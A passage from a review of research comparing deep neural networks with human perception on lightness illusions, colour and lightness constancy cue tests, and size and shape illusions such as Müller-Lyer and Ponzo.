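The network's estimates differed in the same direction as people's matches for the argyle, Koffka, snake and simultaneous-contrast figures, but not for White's illusion or the checkerboard. Even where the directions agreed, the illusions were not necessarily equally strong. The network also estimated reflectance and predicted people's matches better than three classic models of lightness and brightness. The comparison on people's matches is more informative, because some classic models, such as ODOG, are not designed to estimate reflectance.

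The two failures may have separate causes, since White's illusion and assimilation formed separate groups in one of Kobayashi and Shapiro's two experiments. Corney and Lotto's result suggests that the failure on White's illusion may come from training on scenes in which the same lamps light near and far surfaces, since a network would not learn from them to ignore surfaces in another layer. Adding separately lit foreground objects to the renderings could test this.

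### Which results survive a change of network

Patel and colleagues also presented three conference abstracts on closely related networks, and the results vary.

In *A deep convolutional neural network trained to infer surface reflectance*, Patel, Flachot and colleagues (2023) used a 30-layer hourglass network, which squeezes the image into a coarse summary and then expands it again. Skip connections carry fine detail from the early layers directly to the late ones. They trained the network on 100,000 renderings of cubes, rings and other objects with plain or patterned surfaces, under a lamp and background light placed at random.

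*Lightness Illusions Through AI Eyes* (Patel, Flachot and colleagues, 2024) compared several designs, including two convolutional networks (ResNet18 and VGG19) and a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns which ones to relate. *Comparing Deep Neural Network Architectures as Models of Human Lightness* (Patel, Murray and colleagues, 2025) tested four designs that other researchers had already trained to classify photographs or estimate depth.

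| Networks | Argyle | Koffka | Snake | Simultaneous contrast | White's | Checkerboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues (2023) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Patel and colleagues (2024) | Usually not | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually not | Usually not |
| Patel and colleagues (2025) | Yes, but also in control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but also in control | Yes, but also in control |
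| *A deep convolutional neural network trained for lightness constancy* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The Koffka and snake figures give the same result in every row. The results for simultaneous contrast and White's illusion are swapped between the 2023 network and the one in the journal article. Corney and Lotto trained 50 networks and averaged their answers, but a study that trains only one network cannot show whether its results would hold with different random starting values.

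The argyle column matters most, because only MIR reproduced the difference between the argyle figure and its control in Murray's earlier tests. Two of the four studies found that difference in a network that estimates reflectance. In the 2024 study, most networks did not show the argyle illusion, and in the 2025 study, the effect was no weaker in the control. Training a network to estimate reflectance is therefore not enough to produce the human pattern on this figure.

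In the 2025 comparison, designs that estimated reflectance more accurately did not show more human-like illusions, which bears on Corney and Lotto's claim that illusions grow with accuracy. Small networks showed the illusions as well as large ones did, although they estimated reflectance less accurately. Patel and colleagues count this against efficient coding, the theory that illusions result from a visual system compressing images economically.

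In another part of the study, they froze the pre-trained layers and trained only the later layers to estimate reflectance. The estimates became only slightly less accurate, so features learned for classifying photographs or estimating depth carry much of the information a network needs to estimate reflectance.

In both the 2024 and 2025 studies, the pixels that most influenced the estimates were often in the shadowed parts of the figure. This fits the idea that the networks use lighting cues, but it does not show that people use the same ones. Flachot and colleagues removed cues one at a time in a separate experiment and found that networks of this kind achieve constancy differently from people.

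### Networks trained to clean up photographs

Murray's group also trained the same system on a different task, such as cleaning up blurry or distorted images, and the illusions disappeared, according to York University's *How AI is helping York academics understand human vision*. The article concludes that the illusions appear only when a system has to interpret an image, not merely process it. This comparison started a disagreement about which training goals produce illusions.

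Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues had earlier found illusions in networks trained for that sort of processing (*Convolutional Neural Networks Deceived by Visual Illusions*, 2018). They trained three convolutional networks, each with a single hidden layer of eight filters. One removed random noise from photographs, one sharpened blurred photographs, and one removed the colour cast of the lighting. They then ran five figures through each network and checked whether identical targets came out different, and in which direction.

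In greyscale, the denoising network matched the direction of the human effect on four of the five figures, the deblurring network on four and the colour network on three. All three matched it on White's illusion. Two networks reversed the Dungeon illusion, a form of assimilation in which grey squares appear closer in shade to the pattern around them.

*Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues, 2019) tested networks with two and four hidden layers, along with a 17-layer denoiser that other researchers had built for practical use. The smaller networks' outputs shifted in the same direction as human perception in about 80% of cases. The 17-layer network barely changed the figures. In a colour version of the Dungeon figure, for example, both targets had a red value of 0.58. The smallest denoiser returned 0.77 for one and 0.27 for the other,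 while the 17-layer network returned 0.59 and 0.56.

To see how the small networks produced these shifts, Gomez-Villa and colleagues approximated one of them with a single linear filter, in which each output pixel is a weighted sum of nearby input pixels. The approximation captured about 94% of the energy of the network's response to natural images. Its filters combined a small blur with centre-surround patterns, which give a region's centre and surroundings weights of opposite sign, as many cells in the early human visual system do. The published version of the study, *Color illusions also deceive CNNs for low-level vision tasks* (2020), attributes the overall similarity between these networks and people to such filters.

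A simple filter can produce a lightness illusion without any estimate of lighting. In an invented example, one grey target of 0.5 sits on a black surround (0) and an identical one sits on a white surround (1). A blurring filter that gives the target a weight of 0.8 and the surround 0.2 returns 0.4 on black and 0.6 on white, which is assimilation. A sharpening filter with weights of 1.2 and −0.2 returns 0.6 on black and 0.4 on white, which is contrast.

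Filters of this sort work over a fixed number of pixels, so the size of the figure should matter, and it did. The targets in the 2018 study were about 4 pixels wide, and the greyscale Dungeon effect vanished from the denoising network once they reached 8 pixels. People's illusions also weaken as the pattern gets larger, but they strengthen as it shrinks, whereas the network's effect weakened. With filters 15 pixels wide, reducing the targets from 4 pixels to 3 turned assimilation into contrast.

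The 2019 study also simulated a matching experiment with coloured surrounds. To people, a patch's colour appears shifted away from that of its surround. Gomez-Villa and colleagues had the computer search for the patch on a neutral background that gave the same network response as the patch on the coloured surround. The small networks' matches shifted towards the surround's colour instead, and in the four-layer networks these shifts were as large as people's. The 17-layer network had the smallest shifts, a few of them in the human direction.

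This matching test deserves more weight than the count of 80% because it requires only that two responses be equal. Reading an output image as the network's perception assumes that the output means the same thing as the input, as Gomez-Villa and colleagues acknowledge. In their conclusion, they warn against using such networks to study human vision.

### Rebuilding a picture from its edges

Saha and Alvarez (2024), at Harvard, proposed a third training goal. In *Evaluating the Role of Edge-to-Surface Reconstruction as a Unifying Explanation*, they trained a network to reconstruct whole images from only their edges. They consider this similar to what the visual system must do, since many of its early cells respond to edges and few respond to uniform surfaces.

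The main figure was an illusion in which identical discs, one in dark haze and one in light haze, look very different. In two tasks, 59 people matched the brightness of the discs. When the network rebuilt the picture, it made systematic errors consistent with theirs. It also reproduced the snake and Koffka figures and several others, as long as edge information was present and the edge had the same polarity (the same side lighter) all the way around the illusory surface.

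*A Unified Account of Lightness Illusions via Edge-Based Reconstruction of Natural Images* (Saha, Konkle and Alvarez, 2026) extends this to a wide range of lightness illusions, using networks trained on natural images. Some of these illusions had long been taken as evidence that people infer lighting and three-dimensional layout. Saha and colleagues argue that a simpler process, filling in surfaces from edges, is enough to explain them.

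Such a network makes errors because its input contains the steps at edges but not the values of the patches themselves. A patch of 0.5 produces a step up of 0.25 on a background of 0.25 and a step down of 0.25 on a background of 0.75. The network has to estimate the patch's value from these steps and from what pictures usually look like. A patch that is lighter than its surroundings is, on average, fairly light, so the network's estimate will tend to be higher on the darker background.

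A network working from edges also discards much of the effect of lighting without estimating it, because light that changes gradually across a wall produces hardly any edge signal. Edge-based reconstruction may therefore be closer to a crude method of achieving constancy than to an alternative to it. To support the stronger claim that vision need not represent lighting at all, edge-based networks would have to pass tests in which shadows and painted patterns have different correct answers.

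### How far the results conflict

The studies have fewer test figures in common than their conclusions suggest. Gomez-Villa and colleagues used five figures and Murray's group at York University used six, but only White's illusion appears in both sets. The results for that figure go against the York group's generalization. The small denoising and deblurring networks shifted in the human direction, whereas the reflectance network in the York group's journal article did not. The Harvard group's 2024 figures and Murray's both include the snake and Koffka illusions, which both kinds of network reproduce.

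The training goals also differ in what counts as a correct answer.

| Training goal | Input during training | Correct output for a clean illusion figure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising or deblurring, small networks (Gomez-Villa and colleagues) | Noisy or blurred photographs | The figure itself | Shifts mostly in the human direction, but reversed in the matching test |
| Denoising, 17 layers (Gomez-Villa and colleagues) | Noisy photographs | The figure itself | Very weak shifts |
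| Filling in from edges (Saha and Alvarez) | Edges only | The figure itself | Haze, snake, Koffka and other illusions |
| Estimating reflectance (*A deep convolutional neural network trained for lightness constancy*) | Rendered scenes with shadows | Depends on the lighting that the figure suggests | Argyle, Koffka, snake and simultaneous contrast |

A perfect denoiser would return a clean figure unchanged, with its two grey patches still equal. Any illusion in the output is therefore a denoising error, and better denoisers should make fewer such errors. The 17-layer network fits this prediction. Murray's group also used networks with many layers, and the 30-layer version had skip connections, which make it easy to copy the input to the output. In 2018, Gomez-Villa and colleagues found that most of the similar connections they tried removed the greyscale Dungeon and gradient effects from a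 denoising network. The two groups' results therefore probably reflect the same trend in networks with different levels of denoising skill.

Improving a reflectance estimator, by contrast, need not remove an illusion, because the illusion can be the correct answer for the scene that the figure resembles. Richard Murray's group nonetheless expects a limit. According to York University's article, a system that is too powerful may stop showing illusions altogether. For example, a network that had learned to distinguish a printed shadow from a real one would give the two patches the same reflectance.

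Networks that reconstruct images from edges are harder to reconcile with the view that illusions come from estimating reflectance. Their correct output is also the original figure, but their input lacks the information needed to recover it, so improving the network would not necessarily remove the errors. The snake and Koffka illusions cannot settle the question, because both kinds of network reproduce them. A better test would train one network design separately on each of the three goals, show every version the argyle figure, its control, and scenes with either cast shadows or dark paint, and score them all against matches made by the same people.

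The scoring rule also affects how human-like a network looks. The first test by Gomez-Villa and colleagues counted a success whenever the output shifted in the direction of the known human effect. Murray's group compared the networks' responses to the illusion figures with their responses to controls and, in the journal article, with new human matches. In the 2025 study, the argyle and assimilation effects went in the human direction but were just as strong in the controls, so several of the group's networks would look more human-like if only direction counted.

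A network can also respond to an illusion figure internally without showing the illusion in its output. Ranka and Chopra (2026), in *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures*, examined six diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step, and three models trained to label images. They used 35 colour illusions and the same pictures without the surrounding context.

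In the middle layers of Ranka and Chopra's main model, the difference in activity between two physically identical regions was 2.2 to 4.5 times larger with the illusion than without it. Switching off 140 sensitive channels in one of those layers reduced the difference in a later layer by 43.8%, while switching off 140 random channels reduced it by 4.7% on average. Yet when Ranka and Chopra inserted activity from the illusion picture into the processing of the control picture, the output pixels did not measurably change.

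If this holds for Murray's denoising networks, they may still respond to context even though their output no longer shows the illusions. But a difference in internal activity does not mean that one patch appears lighter. The best-matching layers correlated well with FLODOG's predictions for simultaneous contrast (0.78), but the average correlation across the 35 colour illusions was near zero. FLODOG was not designed for colour, so the near-zero correlation is not evidence for or against the comparison with people.

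Research on gloss gives a reason to doubt that physical accuracy is the right goal for a model of human vision. In *Human gloss perception reproduced by tiny neural networks* (2026), the outputs of a large network trained on the true reflectance of glossy surfaces correlated at around 0.9 with the true values but below 0.5 with people's judgements. Small networks trained on the judgements themselves predicted people better. The researchers infer that people judge gloss by fairly simple computations rather than by recovering the physical properties of the surface. Lightness may work differently, since the reflectance network matched people's lightness judgements better than the classic models did. But that network has not been compared with the kind of model that did well for gloss, which here would be a small network trained on people's matches and tested on illusions outside its training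 set.

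## Which cues networks and people use for constancy

A network and a person can judge a surface the same way using different cues. The network might judge a grey patch from the shadow that falls on it, while the person compares the patch with its immediate surroundings. Their judgments would match until they saw a scene in which the two cues conflict. To identify the cues each relies on, researchers give people and a network the same matching task, remove one cue at a time, and record how much constancy each loses. Holway and Boring removed distance cues from a corridor in this way to test size constancy in people. With computer-rendered scenes, a researcher can delete a shadow and leave the rest of the picture almost unchanged.

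### Six versions of a room

Flachot and colleagues used this design for lightness, in the experiment that gave the human Thouless ratio of 0.32. Each patch lay on top of a cube. The reference cube was in the shadow of a large sphere, and the match cube was in the open. The lamp had five intensities, from off to about nine times the strength of a constant background light. It was outside the picture, so observers could judge its strength only from its effects on the scene. Nine people each made 270 settings, taking about seven seconds on each. The researchers told them that speed counted as well as accuracy, to discourage them from reasoning out their answers.

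Flachot and colleagues used six versions of the room. To remove shading or shadows, they copied pixels from a picture of the same room with the lamp off and scaled them to keep the region's average luminance the same. The scores for people are averages over the seven observers they kept.

| Version | Change | People | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | None | 0.32 | 0.79 |
| Contrast | Both patches have equally luminous surroundings | 0.09 | No significant change |
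| Shading | No shading or shadows on the 14 objects | Little change | Lower |
| Shadows | No cast shadows on the floor | Little change | Much lower |
| Shading and shadows | Both of these removed | Slightly lower | Much lower |
| No cues | Everything except the two patches comes from the lamp-off picture | 0.04 | Much lower |

Suppose both cube tops have a reflectance of 0.20 and the reference patch has a reflectance of 0.40, so the patch is twice as luminous as its surroundings. If the match cube gets four times as much light, a patch with a reflectance of 0.40 on its top is still twice as luminous as its surroundings, so an observer who matches this ratio picks the correct reflectance and scores 1. In the contrast version, the match cube's top would have a reflectance of 0.05, which gives it the same luminance as the reference cube's top. A patch twice as luminous as that top has a reflectance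 of 0.10, so an observer who matches the ratio now picks a patch with the same luminance as the reference patch and scores 0.

People lost most of their constancy in the contrast version and hardly any when the shadows disappeared. Several said afterwards that they had not noticed shadows were sometimes missing. Local contrast was clearly their main cue, but they probably did not match the ratio exactly. They scored 0.32 in the normal version, and exact matching would have given them a much higher score if the two cubes had similar reflectances.

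### How the network did it

Flachot and colleagues trained their network on about 121,000 renderings of random geometric objects under random lighting. The network takes a luminance image and outputs a reflectance map and an illuminance map. Training penalised errors in both maps, weighting reflectance four times as heavily, and also penalised any difference between the product of the maps and the original image. On new renderings, the network's median reflectance error was 0.028. Three classic models (ODOG, retinex and a third based on image filtering) did worse than a simple rescaling of the luminance.

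For the matching task, Flachot and colleagues gave the network the same pictures that people had seen. Its Thouless ratio in the normal version averaged 0.79 over three training runs, at least twice the human average. They give that human average as 0.32 when reporting the experiment with people and as 0.38 when comparing people with the network.

The network's illuminance maps help explain its scores. In the normal and contrast versions, the maps correctly showed dimmer light at the reference cube than at the match cube. When the shadow on the floor was removed, they showed about the same light at both cubes, so the network attributed the match patch's higher luminance to a lighter surface. That is a reasonable interpretation of a picture with no shadows, but it means the network depended on a relation between distant parts of the image (the sphere and the shadow it casts), whereas people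 depended mostly on the border of the patch.

The contrast version is a physically possible room, but the versions with pasted pixels are not, so a network that has only seen consistent renderings might do badly on any inconsistent picture, whichever cue is missing. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the illuminance maps changed as expected if a shadow were lost. When the reference patch had a reflectance of 0.60, the network also overestimated the light on the reference cube and showed much weaker constancy, which is unexplained.

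For both people and the network, the logarithm of the chosen reflectance fell in a nearly straight line as the logarithm of the illuminance rose. The cue tests show that the network reached its higher constancy score in a different way from people, which a researcher could miss by looking only at that pattern.

### Noise as a cue to shadow

Flachot and colleagues rendered these pictures by rasterisation, a fast method that leaves no random noise. Ray tracing is more realistic and more common, but it leaves noise that a network can use as a cue.

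A ray tracer calculates each pixel by following a limited number of random light paths back from the virtual camera towards the light sources. In a well-lit area, many paths reach a source and their average is stable. Light reaches a shadow by more indirect routes, so fewer paths succeed, neighbouring pixels vary more, and the shadow looks grainier. If two patches have the same luminance but one is grainier, the grainier patch is probably in dimmer light and therefore has a higher reflectance. A network that learns this rule can estimate reflectance without detecting a shadow or the object that casts it.

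To test this, Flachot and colleagues rendered the scenes again with a ray tracer, using 128 paths per pixel, which leaves visible grain in the shadows. They trained three new networks on 128,000 of these images. The average Thouless ratio was 0.97 in the normal version, 1.01 in the contrast version and 0.95 without cast shadows. It dropped to 0.87 without shading on the objects and to 0.78 without either. A network given almost no shading or shadows therefore did as well as the first network had with every cue available.

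When the noise on the two patches was the only cue, these networks scored 0.07, which is small but significantly above zero. The noise did not help people, who scored 0.29 in the normal version and 0.00 with no other cues, slightly worse than on the smooth pictures.

Only the score of 0.07 isolates the noise, and on its own it would be weak evidence for a large effect. In an earlier conference abstract, *Deep learning models for lightness constancy can exploit both natural lighting cues* (2024), Flachot, Patel and colleagues tested the effect of noise more directly. They tested networks on noisy images, on ray-traced images with eight times as many paths per pixel, and on noise-free images. Networks trained on noise-free images did about equally well on all three. Networks trained on ray-traced images did worst on the noise-free ones, which suggests that they had come to depend on the noise.

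This matters outside vision science because many of the large synthetic datasets for training reflectance-estimating networks are ray-traced. A network could score well on test images from the same renderer but do worse on real photographs, which lack that kind of noise. Flachot and colleagues suggest using rasterised images, mixing the two kinds in training, or removing the noise with software. With any of these methods, they recommend adding a control condition in which good performance should be impossible. If a network scores above zero on pictures meant to contain no information about the lighting, the pictures must contain an unintended cue.

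Such a control measures the full effect of an unwanted cue only if it keeps all of that cue. The no-cue pictures kept the informative noise on the two patches but not on the cubes and walls around them, so the score of 0.07 probably understates how much the noise contributed to the 0.97. A laboratory that trained only one network, or tested it on few images, could easily have dismissed 0.07 as chance.

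### Coloured light

Colour constancy is the same problem, except that the light changes in colour instead of strength. Researchers score it with a colour constancy index, which works like the Thouless ratio, with 1 (or 100%) meaning perfect constancy.

Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022), in *Deep neural models for color classification and color constancy*, trained networks to identify the colour of an object floating in a simple rendered room by choosing one of the 1,600 samples in the Munsell system, a standard catalogue of colours. Six coloured patches on the back wall stayed the same throughout training, so they could serve as a reference for the colour of the light. The researchers trained the networks only under natural lights, then tested them under four new ones, a yellow and a blue within the range of normal daylight and a red and a green outside it.

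The most closely examined network, a small one called DeepCC, had a median index of 1.0 in the normal room and 0.62 without the wall patches. The median was 0.22 when the patches were given the colours they would have under neutral light, which made them misleading. When the object, still under its coloured light, was pasted into a room under neutral light, the median fell below zero, and DeepCC did no better than a control network trained only under neutral light. Human observers would fail this last test too, since nothing in the picture shows that the object is under a different light.

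Four other designs, three of them much larger, kept a median index of 1.0 even with the misleading patches, so they must have estimated the colour of the light from the rest of the room. Even copies of DeepCC that differed only in their random starting weights relied on different cues. Removing all the patches reduced one copy's accuracy by about 20% and another's by 60%, and hiding only the red patch reduced one copy's accuracy by 22% and another's by 2.3%. Networks with the same design and training images can therefore achieve equally good constancy using different cues, and the results of a cue test on one trained network may apply only to that network.

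DeepCC also did better under daylight colours, with an average index of 0.86 under the yellow light and 0.64 under the red. People similarly tend to notice changes in lighting less when they follow the range of daylight. Flachot and colleagues attribute the network's bias to its training lights, which varied mostly in that direction, and suggest that experience may explain the human bias too. The network's bias is hardly surprising, because the red and green lights were unlike anything in its training images. It shows that experience is enough to produce such a bias, but people may have acquired theirs in another way.

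### A network and people in virtual reality

The 2022 study compared its networks only with published findings about people. *Human-aligned evaluation of a pixel-wise DNN color constancy model* (Heidari-Gorji, Gil Rodriguez and Gegenfurtner, 2026) compared a network with people directly, using an experiment that some of the same group had already run on human volunteers.

In that experiment, Gil Rodríguez, Hedjar and colleagues (2024), in *Color constancy mechanisms in virtual reality environments*, put ten people in a virtual office and ten others in a virtual forest. Each person first saw a grey lizard under neutral light. The light then changed colour, and they chose the matching lizard from five. One had the same surface colour as the original, one reflected the same light to the eye, two were in between, and one overcorrected for the light. The researchers neutralised three cues in separate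 conditions:

- For the local surround, they put a leaf under each lizard that kept the same pink appearance in every light.
- For the brightest surface, they added a bright object that stayed neutral in every light.
- For the average colour of the scene, they cancelled the effect of the light, either by adding coloured objects or by changing the surface colours of the things already there.

Heidari-Gorji and colleagues took a network they had trained to estimate surface colour and adjusted its later layers using pictures of the two virtual scenes with every cue intact. They did not train it on the altered scenes. They used its estimate for each lizard to work out which lizard colour it would have matched to the grey one. The table shows how far constancy fell with each change, in percentage points.

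| Cue neutralised | People, office | Network, office | People, forest | Network, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average colour, by changing surfaces | −75 | −87 | −67 | −78 |
| Average colour, by adding objects | −21 | −37 | −11 | −64 |
| Local surround | −24 | −17 | −14 | −16 |
| Brightest surface | −8 | 0 | −1 | −11 |

The network resembles people in three of the four rows, and it followed their results more closely than six other algorithms did. The exception, added objects, is the most informative row. Adding objects and changing surfaces both shift the average colour, but only changing surfaces nearly abolished human constancy. Gil Rodríguez and colleagues concluded that people rely on interpreting the scene, not on averaging its pixels. In the forest, the network lost 64 points when objects were added, close to the 75 points lost by Shades of Gray, an algorithm that estimates the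 light from a kind of average over the image. Heidari-Gorji and colleagues caution that the index is unstable in this condition because the network's estimates for the five lizards were so close together. Even so, the network did not reproduce the difference that suggested people interpret the scene.

A second experiment varied the colour of the leaf. People lost constancy mainly when the light's colour was opposite to the leaf's, such as yellow light with a purple leaf. The network lost about the same amount with opposite and similar colours (3.9 and 3.1 points in the office, 27.6 and 24.6 in the forest). Heidari-Gorji and colleagues list sensitivity to this relationship among the similarities between the network and people, but their results do not support this.

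They also report an overall agreement score of 1.1, where 1 means that the network agrees with the average person as well as individual people agree with one another. The study's preprint, published three months earlier, gave 0.76. The score is the network's raw agreement with people divided by the agreement among people. The agreement among people fell from 0.931 in the preprint to 0.632 in the journal, while the raw agreement was about 0.70 in both versions. The claim that the network predicts the human average better than individuals do therefore depends almost entirely on how the researchers measured human consistency.

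Local surround is the only cue that both this study and the lightness experiment removed, and the results differed. The colour network lost about as much constancy as people did, while the lightness network lost almost none. This may be because the tasks differed. Each virtual scene had one colour of light throughout, while the lightness task compared two patches under different lights, where a shadow is especially useful. A shadow is also a better guide to the strength of the light than to its colour. The conclusion that networks use different cues from people therefore holds only for some networks on some tasks.

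### Why the cues differ

Flachot and colleagues offer four explanations for the gap in their lightness experiment but did not test any of them.

The network may be too powerful to behave like people. People may use local contrast because it takes little computation, while a large network has the capacity to relate a sphere to its shadow. If so, a smaller network would be more human-like, and Patel and colleagues also argued for limiting a network's abilities after their work on lightness illusions. The 2022 colour study gives this idea only partial support. DeepCC, the least accurate design, was the only one whose internal activity arranged colours much as people do. Its arrangement shared 91% of the variation with people's, compared with at most 53% for the other designs. But one of those others had only 0.6 million connections, compared with DeepCC's 3.6 million, so cutting the number of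 connections does not by itself make a network more human-like.

A second possibility is that the scenes were too simple. They had matte surfaces, sharp shadows, two light sources and a flat screen, with no highlights, movement or depth from two eyes. This would lower human scores and make shadows unusually reliable for a network trained on such rooms. There is good evidence for the effect on human scores. Gegenfurtner, Weiss and Bloj (2024), in *Color constancy in real-world settings*, asked 16 people to bring in a familiar object, took it away, and had them pick its colour from memory out of 1,600 samples in offices with coloured filters on the windows. Average constancy was 93.9%, compared with 15% to 80% in earlier laboratory tasks. The result is for colour under a single light, so it cannot be compared directly with 0.32. It suggests that the network's lead over people would shrink in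 a real room, but doesn't show which cues people would use there. Flachot and colleagues propose training networks on scenes with blurred shadows and more complex lighting, to see whether the networks then use local contrast.

The third explanation is the training signal. The network learned from the true reflectance of every pixel, which children never receive, and its training score covered the whole image, which may have favoured a strategy that uses the whole image. The alternative is to train it without the right answers, for example by teaching it which images belong together. But supervision can't be the only factor, because Heidari-Gorji and colleagues also trained their network on true surface colours, and it depended on the local surround about as much as people did.

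Finally, the network was trained on only one task, whereas human vision also has to recognise objects and faces. Cells that respond to contrast help with recognition, and they help fit the wide range of light in natural scenes into the narrower range of signals that nerve cells can carry. People may rely on contrast for lightness because their visual system already computes it for these other purposes. Flachot and colleagues suggest training one network on several tasks at once, which would require a large set of natural images with labelled objects and known lighting.

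The second explanation best accounts for the size of the gap between 0.32 and 0.79, and the fourth gives the most specific reason why people rely on contrast. To tell them apart, researchers could train the same network on richer scenes, then on more tasks, then on both, repeating the six-version test each time.

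## Size, shape and depth in image-trained networks

A network that estimates reflectance outputs the quantity that lightness researchers want to measure. Image classifiers and depth estimators do not output size or shape directly, and researchers cannot question them in words, as *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) does with vision-language models. Researchers must infer size and shape from internal activity or from a depth map.

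### Reading size from a classifier's activity

Biscione, Montero and colleagues (2026) built *MindSet: Vision*, a toolbox of 30 sets of test pictures based on well-known psychology experiments. For size illusions, the toolbox uses a decoder, a small program that learns to estimate a quantity from the activity of a network whose own weights stay fixed. For the Müller-Lyer figure, the method has four steps.

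1. Draw about 5,000 "scrambled" pictures, each with a line of random length and the fins scattered elsewhere on the page.
2. Show them to a trained network and record the activity in each layer.
3. Train a separate decoder for each layer to estimate the length of the line from that activity.
4. Show the network lines with the fins attached, and check whether the decoders overestimate lines with outward fins and underestimate lines with inward ones.

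The scrambled pictures contain the same parts as the illusion figures but don't produce the illusion in people. A decoder trained on them can't have learned the illusion from them, so a bias on the illusion figures must come either from the network's response to attached fins or from the decoder failing on unfamiliar pictures.

Suppose a decoder estimates the length of a 100-pixel line. Estimates of 108 pixels with outward fins and 94 with inward fins would be a plausible Müller-Lyer effect. Estimates of 40 and −20 differ in the same direction, but a line can't have a negative length, so that decoder is no longer measuring length.

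Biscione and colleagues ran 9 of the 30 experiments on 15 networks, including the two that then ranked highest on Brain-Score. Three of the nine concerned size. Most networks showed no Müller-Lyer effect, and results for the Ebbinghaus figure were mixed. The third used the Jastrow figure, in which two identical arcs lie one above the other and people see the lower one as larger. Most networks erred in the same direction, but some estimates were about ten times the true size.

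These results come from whichever layer of each network showed the largest difference. The layer-by-layer results look worse, because in most cases the decoders did not generalise from the scrambled pictures to the illusions, and some gave negative sizes. The network that best distinguished the two Ebbinghaus conditions gave a larger size estimate for the disc among large neighbours, the opposite of the human illusion. One large vision transformer showed the human Müller-Lyer pattern in its middle layers, but its final layer severely underestimated the length of both kinds of line.

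Biscione and colleagues suspect that their decoders were too simple or needed more training. They also warn against reading much into a single layer, since a network has many, or into a significance test, since with thousands of pictures even a tiny difference is statistically significant. The absence of an illusion here is therefore weak evidence about the networks. Attaching fins at right angles to the line could strengthen the test, because they should change its apparent length very little. If a decoder's estimates were still wildly wrong, the decoder would be at fault.

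### The Ponzo and Müller-Lyer figures in earlier networks

The toolbox includes a Ponzo set, but Biscione and colleagues did not test their networks on it. The main result on the Ponzo figure comes from Ward (2019), who tested in *Exploring Perceptual Illusions in Deep Neural Networks* whether networks trained only to recognise objects show the same illusions as people. According to Biscione and colleagues, Ward found a rough Müller-Lyer effect at the final stage of the image classifier VGG-19, but no Ponzo or Ebbinghaus effect. They also cite a 2022 study by Zhang and colleagues that found stronger Müller-Lyer effects in the higher layers of VGG-19 and another classifier, ResNet-101.

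The missing Ponzo effect matters more for constancy than the Müller-Lyer effect does. If people see the Ponzo illusion because they compensate for distance, a network that had learned to compensate should make the same error, and VGG-19 did not. However, this result comes from only one network, and the distance explanation is itself uncertain. *Perceiving object size in pictures involves high-level processing* notes that the mechanism behind this family of illusions is still poorly understood after a century of research, and that some researchers have proposed simpler mechanisms based on image features. In people, the Ponzo figure changes activity in the first visual area of the cortex, possibly because of signals sent back from higher areas. VGG-19 has no such feedback because its layers pass information in only one direction.

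There is good evidence that a network can show the Müller-Lyer illusion without compensating for distance. Zeman, Obst and colleagues (2013), in *The Müller-Lyer Illusion in a Computational Model of Biological Object Recognition*, used HMAX, a model that imitates the stages of object recognition in the brain. They trained it to sort lines into short and long, which it did with over 90% accuracy, and it then showed a human-like bias on Müller-Lyer figures. The training task did not involve distance, so misapplied size constancy is an unlikely cause.

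A simpler cause is that the model measured more than the line. If fins extend 20 pixels beyond each end of a 100-pixel line, the whole figure is 140 pixels wide, but with inward fins it is still 100. If a system locates the ends of the line only roughly, the fins will shift its estimate outwards or inwards. García-Garibay and de Lafuente (2015), in *The Müller-Lyer illusion as seen by an artificial neural network*, point out that people still see the illusion when only the fins remain, which fits this account. But a follow-up on the same kind of model, *Complex cells decrease errors for the Müller-Lyer illusion*, found that units that tolerate small shifts in position reduced the error, so imprecision about position cannot be the only cause.

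Researchers can also produce illusions in a network by training it on people's answers. Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Illusions in Humans and AI*, describe a 2021 study by Kubota and colleagues, whose networks came close to human judgements across several types of illusion and sometimes exaggerated them. *Leveraging Geometric Visual Illusions as Perceptual Inductive Biases for Vision Models* (2025) proposes illusion figures as an extra training task for ordinary vision models. In either case, the illusion is not evidence of how the network interprets scenes, because it comes from the training.

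### Few direct tests of size constancy

Few studies have directly tested size constancy in networks of this kind. None of the studies above used an equivalent of Holway and Boring's corridor, although one would be easy to render. Researchers could place a disc at several distances, remove the distance cues one by one, and train a decoder to estimate the disc's real diameter.

Part of the reason may be that classifiers have little need for size constancy. A classifier should answer "car" for a nearby car, a distant car and a toy car on a table, so it can learn to ignore how large an object appears in the image without estimating the object's actual size. Recognising objects at any image size is therefore a different ability from size constancy, which requires telling the toy from the distant car.

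*Brain-like emergent properties in deep networks* (2024) tests networks for a property found in monkeys, whose visual cells respond differently when the parts of an object change size in proportion than when they change out of proportion. The test measures how far a network's internal activity moves for each kind of change, then divides the difference between the two distances by their sum. Distances of 6 and 4 would give 0.2, and equal distances would give 0. A second index makes the same kind of comparison for an object and the surface it rests on.

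Both indexes are relevant because an object's image shrinks in proportion as the object moves away, along with that of the patch of ground beneath it. A network that responds weakly to proportional change discards some of the effect of distance. But it would also respond weakly to the difference between the car and the toy, so a good score would not establish size constancy.

Other researchers have programmed the relation between size and distance directly. *Amodal Completion and Size Constancy in Natural Scenes* (2015) describes an algorithm that estimates the real sizes of objects in photographs, using the relation

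H₁ / H₂ = (h₁ / h₂) × (Z₁ / Z₂)

where H is an object's real height, h its height in the image and Z its distance. If a car is 1.5 metres tall, a person is 1.8 metres tall, and their images are 50 and 120 pixels tall, the car must be twice as far away. The algorithm compares pairs of objects across many photographs and relies on the fact that things of one type tend to come in a few typical sizes. It achieves a form of size constancy because its designers wrote the geometry into it, so it does not tell us whether a network would learn the same relation from pictures.

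### Slanted shapes and local contours

There is more evidence on shape, though little of it uses slanted discs like Thouless's. Most studies examine which features of a shape a network responds to and whether those features persist when the viewpoint changes.

Psychologists call a feature non-accidental if it looks the same from nearly every angle. A curved edge almost always casts a curved image, but the amount of curvature varies with the angle. People notice a change from curved to straight more easily than a change from slightly to strongly curved. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, found that classifiers trained on ordinary photographs develop a similar sensitivity without being trained on such shapes. They also found that the networks accounted for human shape judgements that earlier models mostly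 could not.

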